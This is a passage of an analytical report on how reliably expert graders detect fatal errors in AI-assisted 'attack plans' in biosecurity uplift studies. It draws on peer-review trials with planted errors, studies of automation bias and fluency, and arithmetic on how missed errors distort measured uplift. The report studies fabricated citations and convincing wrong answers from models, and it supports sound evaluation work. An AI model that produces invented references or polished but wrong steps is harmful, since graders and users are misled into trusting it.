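Many invented references survive into finished work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 2025 papers in four large online collections would contain about 147,000 of them if the trend up to August continued. Most affected papers had only a few, mixed in with real ones, which suggests that authors accepted some of a model's suggestions without checking them all. Expert readers don't reliably catch them. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written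 text, scanned submissions to a machine-learning conference and found 50 with invented citations that peer reviewers had not flagged. Reviewers may rarely look up references, so this is better evidence of whether they check than of whether they could spot an invented one.

A false reference can make a plan fail if a step depends on it, for example when the plan cites a non-existent paper as evidence that a quantity works. An invented material can stop a plan outright, but no published study seems to measure how often models put non-existent reagents or products into laboratory protocols.

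The nearest measurement is of how models respond to made-up microbe names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 such names and asked how much was known about each, explicitly allowing them to answer that they did not know. The models treated the name as real in 33.6% of about 11,400 answers. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 92% by model, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. The test measures whether a model accepts a false name from somebody else, which may happen more or less often than inventing one.

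A model can also name a real product that does not belong. *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software* describes a small pilot that asked four free chatbots which statistical software five medical articles had used. One review article had used none, but all four chatbots named at least one program for it, in some cases with a version number. The programs exist, so looking them up would not reveal the mistake. A grader would have the same problem with a plan that calls for a real but unsuitable chemical, because a catalogue search would find it.

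### Do people make different errors without AI?

No published study appears to compare the types of error in plans written with and without AI on the same task. Anthropic published the average number of fatal errors for its trial groups but did not break them down by type. BenchBench-Protocol has no human scores for comparison, and LabCompiler includes iGEM protocols but no matching set written by models.

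Assisted and unaided plans plausibly contain different kinds of errors. Someone working alone who does not know a quantity may leave it out, write something vague or look it up, whereas a language model will usually supply a number. If so, unaided plans would contain more gaps, and assisted plans more false statements in steps that look complete. OpenAI's assisted participants wrote longer answers, which fits this explanation, but OpenAI did not classify the errors.

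Some evidence points the other way. Graders in RAND's trial criticised one assisted plan partly for lacking detail. The AI systems in the study of sequencing protocols left out recoverable information slightly more often than they added unsupported material. People also confidently write down wrong numbers, and an assisted plan can contain the writer's mistakes as well as the model's.

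## How many planted errors do experts find?

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in an ordinary plan, so researchers who want a detection rate use the planted-error method. They take a text that they have good reason to think is sound, insert mistakes, give it to experts and count how many of those mistakes the experts report.

The count covers only planted errors, so an expert who spots a mistake that was already in the text gets no credit. The errors researchers choose to plant may also be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes writers really make. Li and colleagues tested a language model on both kinds, and it recognised planted errors slightly more often than natural ones, but nobody knows whether the same is true of human experts.

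Published uplift trials don't report testing their graders with planted errors, so the nearest evidence comes from experts who review papers for journals and from scientists answering questions about laboratory protocols.

### Nine major errors in a medical paper

The BMJ, a general medical journal, ran a trial to test whether training improves its reviewers. For the trial, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published papers, removed the authors' names and inserted 14 errors into each, nine major and five minor. All three papers reported randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work, a subject the researchers chose because it applies to every area of health care.

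Just over 600 reviewers agreed to take part. They were unpaid, had three weeks for each paper, received the journal's standard guidance, and knew that the papers were part of a study. Two researchers, who did not know who had written each review, counted the planted errors it mentioned. Their counts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. The reviewers found about one in five minor errors, according to figures from the same trial cited by Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing.

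In all three papers, reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns people to groups that can make the groups unequal from the start. Doctors who appraise trials learn to check for this. The reviewers were more likely to miss errors about the study's context.

Some reviewers also found many more errors than others. Suppose that every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each major error in the first paper, and that finding one had no bearing on finding another. The spread of their scores, measured by the standard deviation, would then be:

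√(9 × 0.29 × 0.71) ≈ 1.4 errors

Houghton gives a spread of 1.9 for that paper, so the reviewers probably differed in skill or effort. Such differences matter in an uplift study with only a handful of graders.

An earlier trial had a similar result. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight (25%). According to the researchers' summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, some reviewers found none, and nobody found more than five.

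Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites research in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Such deficiencies are usually missing information, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others, but it gives no reason to think reviewers do better on real papers.

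### Why a reviewer who misses errors may still reject the paper

A reviewer who mentions three errors out of nine has not necessarily missed the other six. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) advises reviewers who find a truly fatal flaw to stop there, describe it, and say that they did not review the rest. Schroter and colleagues acknowledged that some of their reviewers may have done something similar.

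Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them reported the biased randomisation, compared with more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection.

Even so, verdicts were much better than error counts. Reviewers without training found only 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper, but 76% of them recommended rejecting it, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right decision for papers this poor. A reviewer needs only one serious error to reject a paper, and these papers offered nine chances to find one. If each error has the same chance of being found, independently of the others, then:

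chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − detection rate)^number of errors

A reader who catches each error 30% of the time has a 96% chance of finding at least one error in a paper with nine, a 76% chance with four, 51% with two and 30% with one. That reader would therefore usually pass a paper with a single fatal error.

Attack plans are hardest to grade when they are closest to working, because a plan with only one fatal error gives the grader only one chance to catch it. The protocols that biologists wrote with Claude Mythos Preview had more than four fatal errors each on average, by the graders' count, so even an inattentive grader would usually have found a reason to fail one. Anthropic's graders also had to count the errors, so they couldn't stop at the first.

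Reviewers can find an error without recognising that it is fatal. By the formula above, about 95% of the BMJ's reviewers should have found at least one major error in the first paper. But only 70% of those who went on to review another paper, and 58% of those who dropped out, recommended rejecting the first. Part of the gap probably arises because the weakest reviewers found nothing. Others presumably noticed a major error but thought the authors could fix it. Graders of attack plans must likewise judge whether an attacker could work around a mistake.

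### Does training help?

After the first paper, the researchers compared three randomly assigned groups of reviewers. One attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial, another received a self-taught package based on the same material, and the third had no training. All three groups reviewed the second paper two to three months later.

| Training | Major errors found, paper 2 | Major errors found, paper 3 | Recommended rejecting paper 2 |
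|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper, but they still missed around six of the nine. On the third paper, about six months later, the trained groups were still ahead, but the differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' starting scores and multiple comparisons.

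The increase in rejections is harder to interpret. Training may have taught reviewers to recognise a hopeless paper, or it may have made them harsher on every paper. The researchers could have told these apart by including a sound paper and measuring the false-alarm rate, but all three papers were full of errors.

The workshop group's reviews scored only slightly higher than the untrained group's on a standard measure of quality, though most of the reviewers had expected the training to improve their reviews. That includes 81% of those who answered the question after the workshop.

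A review of 10 studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials, including the BMJ's, and found no effect of training on review quality, though the results varied a lot between trials. A short briefing is therefore unlikely to help graders much on its own, although these courses taught general appraisal and not the specific errors to expect in a particular text.

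### Errors in laboratory protocols

Peer reviewers look mainly for faults in a study's design. A grader of an attack plan needs to judge whether a procedure would work, and tests based on laboratory protocols come closer to measuring this. In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI (2025) reports scientists' scores on several question sets that it also used to test its models.

One set adapts 108 questions from ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test made by FutureHouse, a research organisation. Each question presents a common published protocol with an added error that OpenAI calls "egregious", describes what happened when somebody followed the instructions, and asks how to fix them. For example, a question might give a salt-water recipe with 90 g of salt, describe blood cells shrivelling in the solution, and ask what to change. OpenAI removed the answer options, so people had to write their own answers.

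Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took this version. The median score was 42%, so a typical scientist could not fix most of the errors, even after learning how the procedure had failed. The group's consensus scored 54%, which suggests that the scientists did not all miss the same questions.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench around procedures that nobody can look up. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They wrote three questions about each protocol, and each question introduced a subtle or realistic mistake and described the failure that followed. Other experts reviewed the questions.

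Twelve PhD experts who had not written the questions then answered them. OpenAI reports that their 80th percentile score was 36.4%, so the typical score was probably lower. Experts did better on the ProtocolQA questions, but those used familiar procedures and more obvious mistakes, and we can't tell how much each of these helped.

| Test | Experts | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
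| Godlee and colleagues | 221 peer reviewers | Review a paper with 8 planted weaknesses | 25% found on average |
| Schroter and colleagues | More than 400 peer reviewers per paper | Review papers with 9 planted major errors each | 29–33% found on average |
| OpenAI: ProtocolQA, open answers | 19 PhD scientists | Fix an error in a common protocol | Median score 42% |
| OpenAI: TroubleshootingBench | 12 PhD experts | Fix an error in an unpublished protocol | 80th percentile score 36.4% |

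The two kinds of percentage measure different things. A peer reviewer had to notice an error without knowing it was there. A scientist answering OpenAI's questions knew that something had gone wrong but had to name the right remedy, and presumably got no credit for finding the faulty step if they proposed the wrong change. That scientist might still have done well as a grader, who only needs to see that the step would fail.

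### What moves the scores

Experts tend to score higher when they can choose from a list. OpenAI also used a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, written with Gryphon Scientific. The 80th percentile score for PhD experts was 63%, compared with 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, and the experts' consensus score was 80%. Guessing explains some of the difference. If each question had four options and experts guessed at random whenever they did not know, a score of 63% would mean they knew about 51% of the answers. The options also remind people of possibilities they might not have considered.

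But the tests contained different questions, so the gap can't all be due to format. Experts averaged only 40% on another multiple-choice set, 350 troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, so hard questions can stay hard even with a list of options. A grader reading a plan has no list of possible faults unless the rubric includes one.

**Expertise.** Seniority does not seem to make someone a better reviewer. One analysis of 286 pairs of reviews, in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, found no detectable effect of holding a PhD or medical degree, of academic rank, or of the number of papers reviewed each year. Reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics scored somewhat higher. The analysis measured overall review quality rather than errors found, but the pattern makes sense if reviewers mainly benefit from knowing the methods used in the text. By the same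 reasoning, an uplift study would gain more from a grader who has carried out a similar procedure than from a more senior scientist who hasn't.

The BMJ's reviewers spent about two hours on a paper, though the time varied widely. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones, yet found slightly more errors in it. Its errors may have been easier to spot, and practice may have helped. The trial did not vary the time allowed, so we can't tell from it whether four hours would have been better than two.

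The reviewers were unpaid and faced no consequences for missing an error. They also knew they were in a study, which might have made them more careful, or less careful because no real publication decision was at stake. A few searched for the papers online and found the published originals. Some of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that somebody had corrupted them and looked harder.

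Godlee and colleagues tested whether knowing about the study affected reviewers by not telling one of their five groups. The groups did not differ significantly in how many weaknesses they found. Hiding the authors' names did not help, nor did asking reviewers to sign their reports.

Reviewers who volunteer may be better than average. In the BMJ trial, reviewers who completed only the first paper found 2.11 major errors in it on average, while those who continued found 2.67. If willingness to take part goes with skill or effort, the reviewers who declined at the start would probably have found fewer errors too.

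### How far these results apply to attack plans

Graders in uplift studies have some advantages over peer reviewers. They know that participants often write plans that would fail, and they may have much more time to read them. RAND's graders spent two days on discussion alone. Many also have a rubric that points them to particular steps. A reviewer who forgets to think about randomisation will miss the fault in it, but a grader with a rubric item on the salt concentration has a reason to check the 90 g.

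Graders also lack a clue that OpenAI's scientists had. Nobody has carried out the plan, so there is no report of shrivelled cells from which to infer that something is wrong with the salt. The grader must decide whether a long document contains an error at all, as well as find it. A grader who expects most plans to fail may search harder, but may also reject a sound plan because of an unfamiliar but workable step. Neither the peer-review trials nor OpenAI's tests show how often graders reject sound plans for this reason.

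The subject matter is a larger difference. Schroter and colleagues chose papers that any of the journal's reviewers could follow, and the average reviewer still found no more than a third of the major errors. An attack plan spans several specialities, so a specialist might find well over a third of the errors in the part they know and almost none elsewhere. If the plan has a single fatal error, the grader's chance of catching it depends mostly on whether the error is in their field.

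## Does polished, confident writing make graders miss errors?

Graders cannot check every step of a long plan against something they know for certain, so they judge partly by whether the text sounds right. If fluent writing makes wrong steps sound right, graders will miss more errors in polished plans than in plain ones. Experiments suggest that fluent writing has this effect on lay readers. The evidence about experts is less direct. Experts often accept wrong advice from a computer, but few studies can show whether good prose was the reason.

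### How good writing could hide a mistake

People tend to judge a sentence more likely to be true when it is easier to understand, whether because the wording is familiar, the layout is clear or they have met the claim before. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite a 1999 paper by the psychologists Reber and Schwarz for this effect. They also mention research in which statements seemed truer coming from a native speaker than from someone with a foreign accent.

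A grader's general impression of a text can also affect how they score its particular qualities. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Elangovan and colleagues cite a 1977 paper on it by Nisbett and Wilson. A grader who likes how clearly a saline recipe sets out its steps may give it a good mark for accuracy without working out whether 90 g is the right amount of salt.

A confident tone may also make the writer seem competent. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, proposed that readers are more likely to believe a statement presented as plain fact, and that technical language makes a writer seem knowledgeable. They drew on research on how listeners judge a speaker's intelligence and trustworthiness from tone and style.

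If graders miss errors because a plan is easy to read, a clear plan should make them less careful even when it admits its uncertainties. If they miss errors because the plan sounds confident, words like "roughly" and "check this first" should prompt closer scrutiny, however well it reads. Language models tend to write text that is both easy to read and confident, so an ordinary uplift study can't separate the two effects.

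The effect of polish may weaken with time. Elangovan and colleagues note that an attractive design influences people most when they first use a product or test it only once, and much less later. By analogy, a grader who spends two days with a plan may be less swayed by its polish than one who reads it in an hour.

### Experiments on tone and length

Hosking and colleagues tested the idea about confidence directly. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to respond either cautiously, as if they did not know the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, then marked which kinds of error each of the 1,500 answers contained.

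Changing an answer's tone can also change how many real errors it contains, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error and compared their marks with the crowd workers'. The crowd workers reported too few factual errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones.

Cautious writing also seems to have led crowd workers to report errors that weren't there. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less, but the crowd workers thought the cautious answers had more. Complex language did not significantly change the number of factual errors that crowd workers reported.

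Hosking and colleagues also found something like a halo effect. In an earlier part of the study, they sometimes showed crowd workers an answer to a different question. This didn't make the answer less accurate or more self-contradictory, but the crowd workers marked it down on both counts as well as for irrelevance. The researchers suspected that people quickly form an opinion of an answer and let it influence everything else they judge.

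The experiment's main weakness is its benchmark. The researchers who designed the study also decided which answers were wrong, and they acknowledged that their marks were not strictly unbiased. The crowd workers also had no special knowledge of the topics.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared crowd workers with better-qualified readers. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were factually correct but had spelling or grammatical mistakes, as if a learner of English had written them. Half were about 100 words long and half about 50. The judges saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie.

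The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Each version started at 1,000 and gained or lost points with each comparison. If one version is rated 100 points above another, judges should prefer it about 64% of the time. The table shows some of the ratings.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | "Expert" readers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
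| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct, long, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Fluent, long, several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Fluent, long, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |

Crowd workers rated a fluent answer full of major errors slightly above a correct answer with bad grammar, and well above a correct short answer. Expert readers rated the fluent answer well below both. Wu and Aji also used GPT-4 as a judge. All the judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4 the most and the experts the least.

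That result is less reassuring than it looks, because Wu and Aji chose their 20 experts for having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not for knowing the subject. The major errors were also easy to spot. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a practice called Floga, a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The minor errors, which were invented names and wrong numbers, are closer to the 90 g of salt. The experts rated fluent answers containing several of these minor errors about the same as short correct answers. They judged only 200 pairs, so small differences between their ratings mean little.

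Training may make the problem worse. Developers often train language models to give answers that people prefer, and Wen and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of training made models' wrong answers more convincing. Hosking and colleagues had found an earlier hint of this in Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data and sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good.

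All three studies tested models that are now outdated. In a more recent study, *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several chatbots over three rounds. They often mixed up criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let well-written wrong answers pass. But the researchers changed the scoring method as well as the tasks between rounds, so the harder tasks may not be the only cause. If they are one cause, the problem is probably worse for attack plans, because they are long and dense.

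### Doctors given wrong advice

Studies of doctors are more informative about experts, because researchers can compare what doctors do when a computer's advice is right and when it is wrong. Many of these studies examine automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

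Physicians given flawed recommendations in half their cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given only unaltered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the first group did as well as the second on the cases without wrong advice, the errors lowered their scores by about 28 points on the cases with it.

This trial varied whether the advice was right but not how well it was written, so it can't show whether polish helped the wrong recommendations pass.

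Wrong advice can mislead experts even when it contains no prose. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on a standard scale, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

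| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists were reacting to a category with no fluent explanation attached, so some of the deference in studies of chatbots probably has nothing to do with style. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

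Other clinicians show a smaller drop. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision-support system were right 62.5% of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it did not. Their confidence did not depend on whether the system was right. If graders also feel equally sure when they are wrong, a panel can't use their confidence to find doubtful verdicts.

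### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

References are also part of a plan's polish because they make it look researched. A study of dermatology physicians gives some idea of how experts respond to them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and uses a language model to write an answer with citations. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

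CORA helped overall, raising the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones wrong.

In 48 cases, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians found no citation that supported CORA's answer in 25 of these, and kept their own answer in 23 (92%). In the other 23 cases, they thought at least one citation supported CORA, and kept their own answer in only 8 (35%).

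Experts' resistance fell by more than half when a wrong answer had a convincing citation, but the citations may not have caused the whole drop, because the researchers did not randomly decide which wrong answers had them. Physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to see the citations as supporting CORA. Some questions may also have been harder, with sources that did seem to support the wrong answer. A trial that randomly attached good-looking references to half of the wrong answers would show how much the references themselves contributed.

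The physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations, though citations sometimes misled them. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who checked a question found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Clear technical writing may likewise be a useful but imperfect sign of knowledge for graders, though language models have probably made it less reliable.

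Graders of attack plans may find references harder to judge than these physicians did. CORA displayed its sources beside the answer, and the study required physicians to assess each one. A grader reading a long plan might see only a reference at the end of a sentence and assume it supports the number before it.

### Experts on familiar ground

Knowledge does help protect people from wrong suggestions. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted them more than twice as often as the least experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check independently.

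Both findings make sense if readers rely on style only when they have nothing better to judge by. A chemist who makes saline every week knows that a litre needs 9 g of salt and will notice if a plan says 90 g, however well the sentence is written. A reader who would have to look up the convention and do the multiplication may accept the sentence without checking it.

Detailed writing may even help experts find mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment on how radiologists use different kinds of explanation from a language model. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade report on this research, the three formats were a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. GPT-4 wrote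 all of them, and the researchers left its errors in. Radiologists did best with the step-by-step argument.

Readers have more chances to notice an error in an argument they can follow than in a bare conclusion. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The results are probably mixed because explanations help readers who can check them but reassure those who can't.

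This protection has limits. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and no grader is an expert in every field an attack plan covers.

One of Anthropic's expert testers suspected that Claude Mythos Preview seemed most helpful in unfamiliar fields partly because users couldn't see its errors there. This is one person's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the evidence from medicine. If the tester is right, the parts of a plan that most impress a grader may be the parts they are least able to judge. Because the model sounds equally confident throughout, its tone wouldn't help the grader decide which of those parts to look up.

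### Who the grader thinks wrote the plan

Beliefs about a text's author can also change how carefully people read it. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 members of the public 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either no label or the same one of four authorship labels on every comment. Most participants saw a false label, because people had written every comment with help from AI.

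Participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. The average ratings for the comments containing fallacies were:

| Label on the comment | Average rating for flawed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The labels that put a human first made people more forgiving of bad reasoning, but ratings of the sound comments were about the same under every label. Participants who saw the human-first labels also finished about three minutes sooner on average, which suggests that they read less critically.

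Readers were equally lenient toward text labelled "written by a human" and "written by a human with AI assistance", the labels that would truthfully describe the control and assisted plans. If graders behaved the same way, telling them how each plan was written would do little to favour either arm. Readers were strictest with no label, which is roughly the position of a blinded grader. But these were lay readers looking for faulty arguments, and an expert checking quantities might respond differently.

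Experts may not be able to tell which plans involved AI. Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans*, asked 21 people who work with data management plans whether a human or a language model had written each plan they read. Only 3 recognised the GPT-4.1 plan as a language model's, while 15 recognised the one by the openly available Llama 3.3. Seven thought a language model had written a human's plan.

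### Counting errors without an answer key

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, requires applicants to submit a plan for storing and sharing their data. Zeinali and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models could draft these plans well. The evaluators, many of them librarians and research support staff, each read three plans for different projects, one by a human, one by GPT-4.1 and one by Llama 3.3. For each of a plan's six sections, they ticked the kinds of error they noticed, including inaccurate information, missing content, vague language and poor grammar.

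The evaluators ticked 48 errors in the GPT-4.1 plans, 147 in the human plans and 153 in the Llama plans, or about 2, 7 and 7 per plan. They were satisfied with 19 of the 21 GPT-4.1 plans, compared with 9 of the human ones.

The evaluators recorded a third as many errors in GPT-4.1's plans as in people's, but nobody had established how many errors each plan contained, so the count doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 made fewer errors or the evaluators missed more of them. Some of the categories, such as vague language and poor organisation, describe the writing itself, so a fluent plan ought to score well on them. Inaccuracies were harder to judge because nobody had the full research proposals, and an evaluator could not check whether a sensible-sounding arrangement suited the actual project.

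Style may have affected the evaluators' judgments. Zeinali and colleagues also used software to measure how close in meaning each model's plans were to official samples. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.64 and Llama 0.61, yet the evaluators ticked three times as many errors in Llama's plans. The researchers reasonably concluded that automatic measures may miss qualities that experts care about. Another possible explanation is that the two models' plans had fairly similar content and the evaluators reacted partly to how well each one read. Only a test using plans with known errors could separate these explanations.

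When graders in an uplift study report fewer fatal errors in assisted plans, the model may have removed errors or made them harder to see.

### A test that changes only the writing

None of these experiments gave experts the same attack plan in plain and polished versions, and RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic do not report doing so in their published trials. Hosking and colleagues came closest to isolating style, but their readers were not experts and their models wrote a new answer for each tone.

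The test needs four versions of each plan, either sound or flawed and either plain or polished. It can use harmless laboratory procedures, so researchers can carry out the sound version to make sure that it works and the flawed one to make sure that it fails. For a litre of 0.9% salt solution, the versions might be:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Weigh 9 g salt. Stir into some water till gone. Top up to 1 litre. | Begin by weighing 9 g of sodium chloride. Stir it into a portion of the water until it has dissolved, then bring the solution up to a final volume of one litre. |
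| **Flawed** | Weigh 90 g salt. Stir into some water till gone. Top up to 1 litre. | Begin by weighing 90 g of sodium chloride. Stir it into a portion of the water until it has dissolved, then bring the solution up to a final volume of one litre. |

The two flawed versions contain the same mistake, and neither polished version adds a step, a reference or a fact. Anyone who uses a language model to polish a plan would have to check this, since the model might quietly correct the 90 g or add details. Length should be handled separately, because a longer plan gives a grader more to check as well as looking more expert. The researchers should also ask a separate group of readers whether the polished versions read better, as Hosking and colleagues did for tone.

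Graders then decide whether each plan would work. Researchers compare the detection rates for the two flawed versions and the false-alarm rates for the two sound ones. They need both, as these invented results show:

| Possible effect of polish | Flawed plans flagged, plain → polished | Sound plans flagged, plain → polished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% → 80% | 30% → 30% |
| Errors become harder to see | 80% → 60% | 30% → 30% |
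| Graders become more lenient about everything | 80% → 60% | 30% → 10% |
| Errors become easier to see | 80% → 90% | 30% → 30% |

Polish makes graders miss the same number of fatal errors in the second and third rows. In the third row, though, they also reject fewer sound plans, and the gap between their rejection rates for flawed and sound plans stays at 50 points. They can still tell good plans from bad ones about as well as before, but they are less likely to reject plans of either kind. An experiment with only flawed plans could not distinguish these two rows. The last row is a real possibility, given how the radiologists responded to step-by-step arguments.

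The size of the test depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose graders catch 80% of the fatal errors in plain plans and 60% in polished ones. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and no more than a 5% chance of announcing one that isn't there. For these standards, the usual formula multiplies by 1.96 and 0.84:

gradings per version = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)²

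Here 0.7 is the average of the two detection rates, and 0.3 is one minus that average. The result is just over 81, so each version needs 82 independent gradings and the four versions need 328. That is also enough to tell a false-alarm rate of 30% from one of 10%, which takes 62 gradings per version. Smaller effects need many more gradings, and telling 80% from 70% would take 294 per version.

With eight graders, the number RAND used, each grader would read 41 plans. At the two hours BMJ reviewers typically spent on a paper, that would take 82 hours each, although a one-page protocol should take far less time. No grader should see the same procedure twice, since someone who spots the 90 g in one version will look for it in the next. The researchers would therefore need at least 41 different procedures.

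Forty-one judgements from one person are not fully independent, because a careless grader will be careless throughout. Giving every grader a mix of all four versions helps, because an unusually strict or lenient grader then affects plain and polished plans alike. The graders should come from different specialities, and each should grade some procedures inside their field and some outside it. If polish mainly fools people who can't check the content, its effect should be larger on the procedures outside their field.

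## Does missing errors inflate measured uplift or hide it?

Missed errors can either inflate measured uplift or hide it. If graders miss fatal errors equally often in both arms, the model looks less helpful than it is. If they miss more of them in the assisted arm, perhaps because its plans read better, the model can look more helpful than it is, even if it doesn't help at all. We can calculate the size of each effect with simple arithmetic.

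### What share of plans do graders pass?

Suppose graders decide only whether each plan contains a fatal error. They should pass a plan without one, which we can call sound. Three numbers determine the share of plans they actually pass:

- v is the share of plans that are truly sound.
- d is the detection rate, here the share of flawed plans that graders fail.
- f is the false-alarm rate.

Graders pass 1 − f of the sound plans and let through 1 − d of the flawed ones, so the measured share is:

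m = v(1 − f) + (1 − v)(1 − d)

If 10 of 100 control-arm plans are sound, and graders catch 80% of the flawed plans and never fail a sound one, they pass all 10 sound plans and 18 of the 90 flawed ones. The measured share of sound plans is then 28%, nearly three times the true 10%, and almost two thirds of the plans that passed would not work.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same formula for language models that mark answers as right or wrong. They show that the measured share is too high whenever the true share is below this level:

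(1 − d) ÷ (1 − d + f)

A judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones passes the correct number overall when 75% of the answers are right. Sound attack plans are probably much rarer, so we should expect graders to pass too many in both arms. The effect on measured uplift depends on how much this excess differs between the arms.

### Four cases

The four cases below differ only in the assisted arm. All use the control arm just described, in which 10% of plans are sound and 28% pass.

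| Case | Sound plans | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Plans passed | True uplift | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Graders equally good in both arms | 20% | 80% | 0% | 36% | +10 points, 2 times | +8 points, 1.29 times |
| 2. No real uplift, more errors missed | 10% | 60% | 0% | 46% | None | +18 points, 1.64 times |
| 3. Real uplift, more errors missed | 20% | 60% | 0% | 52% | +10 points, 2 times | +24 points, 1.86 times |
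| 4. Graders suspicious of AI text | 20% | 95% | 20% | 20% | +10 points, 2 times | −8 points, 0.71 times |

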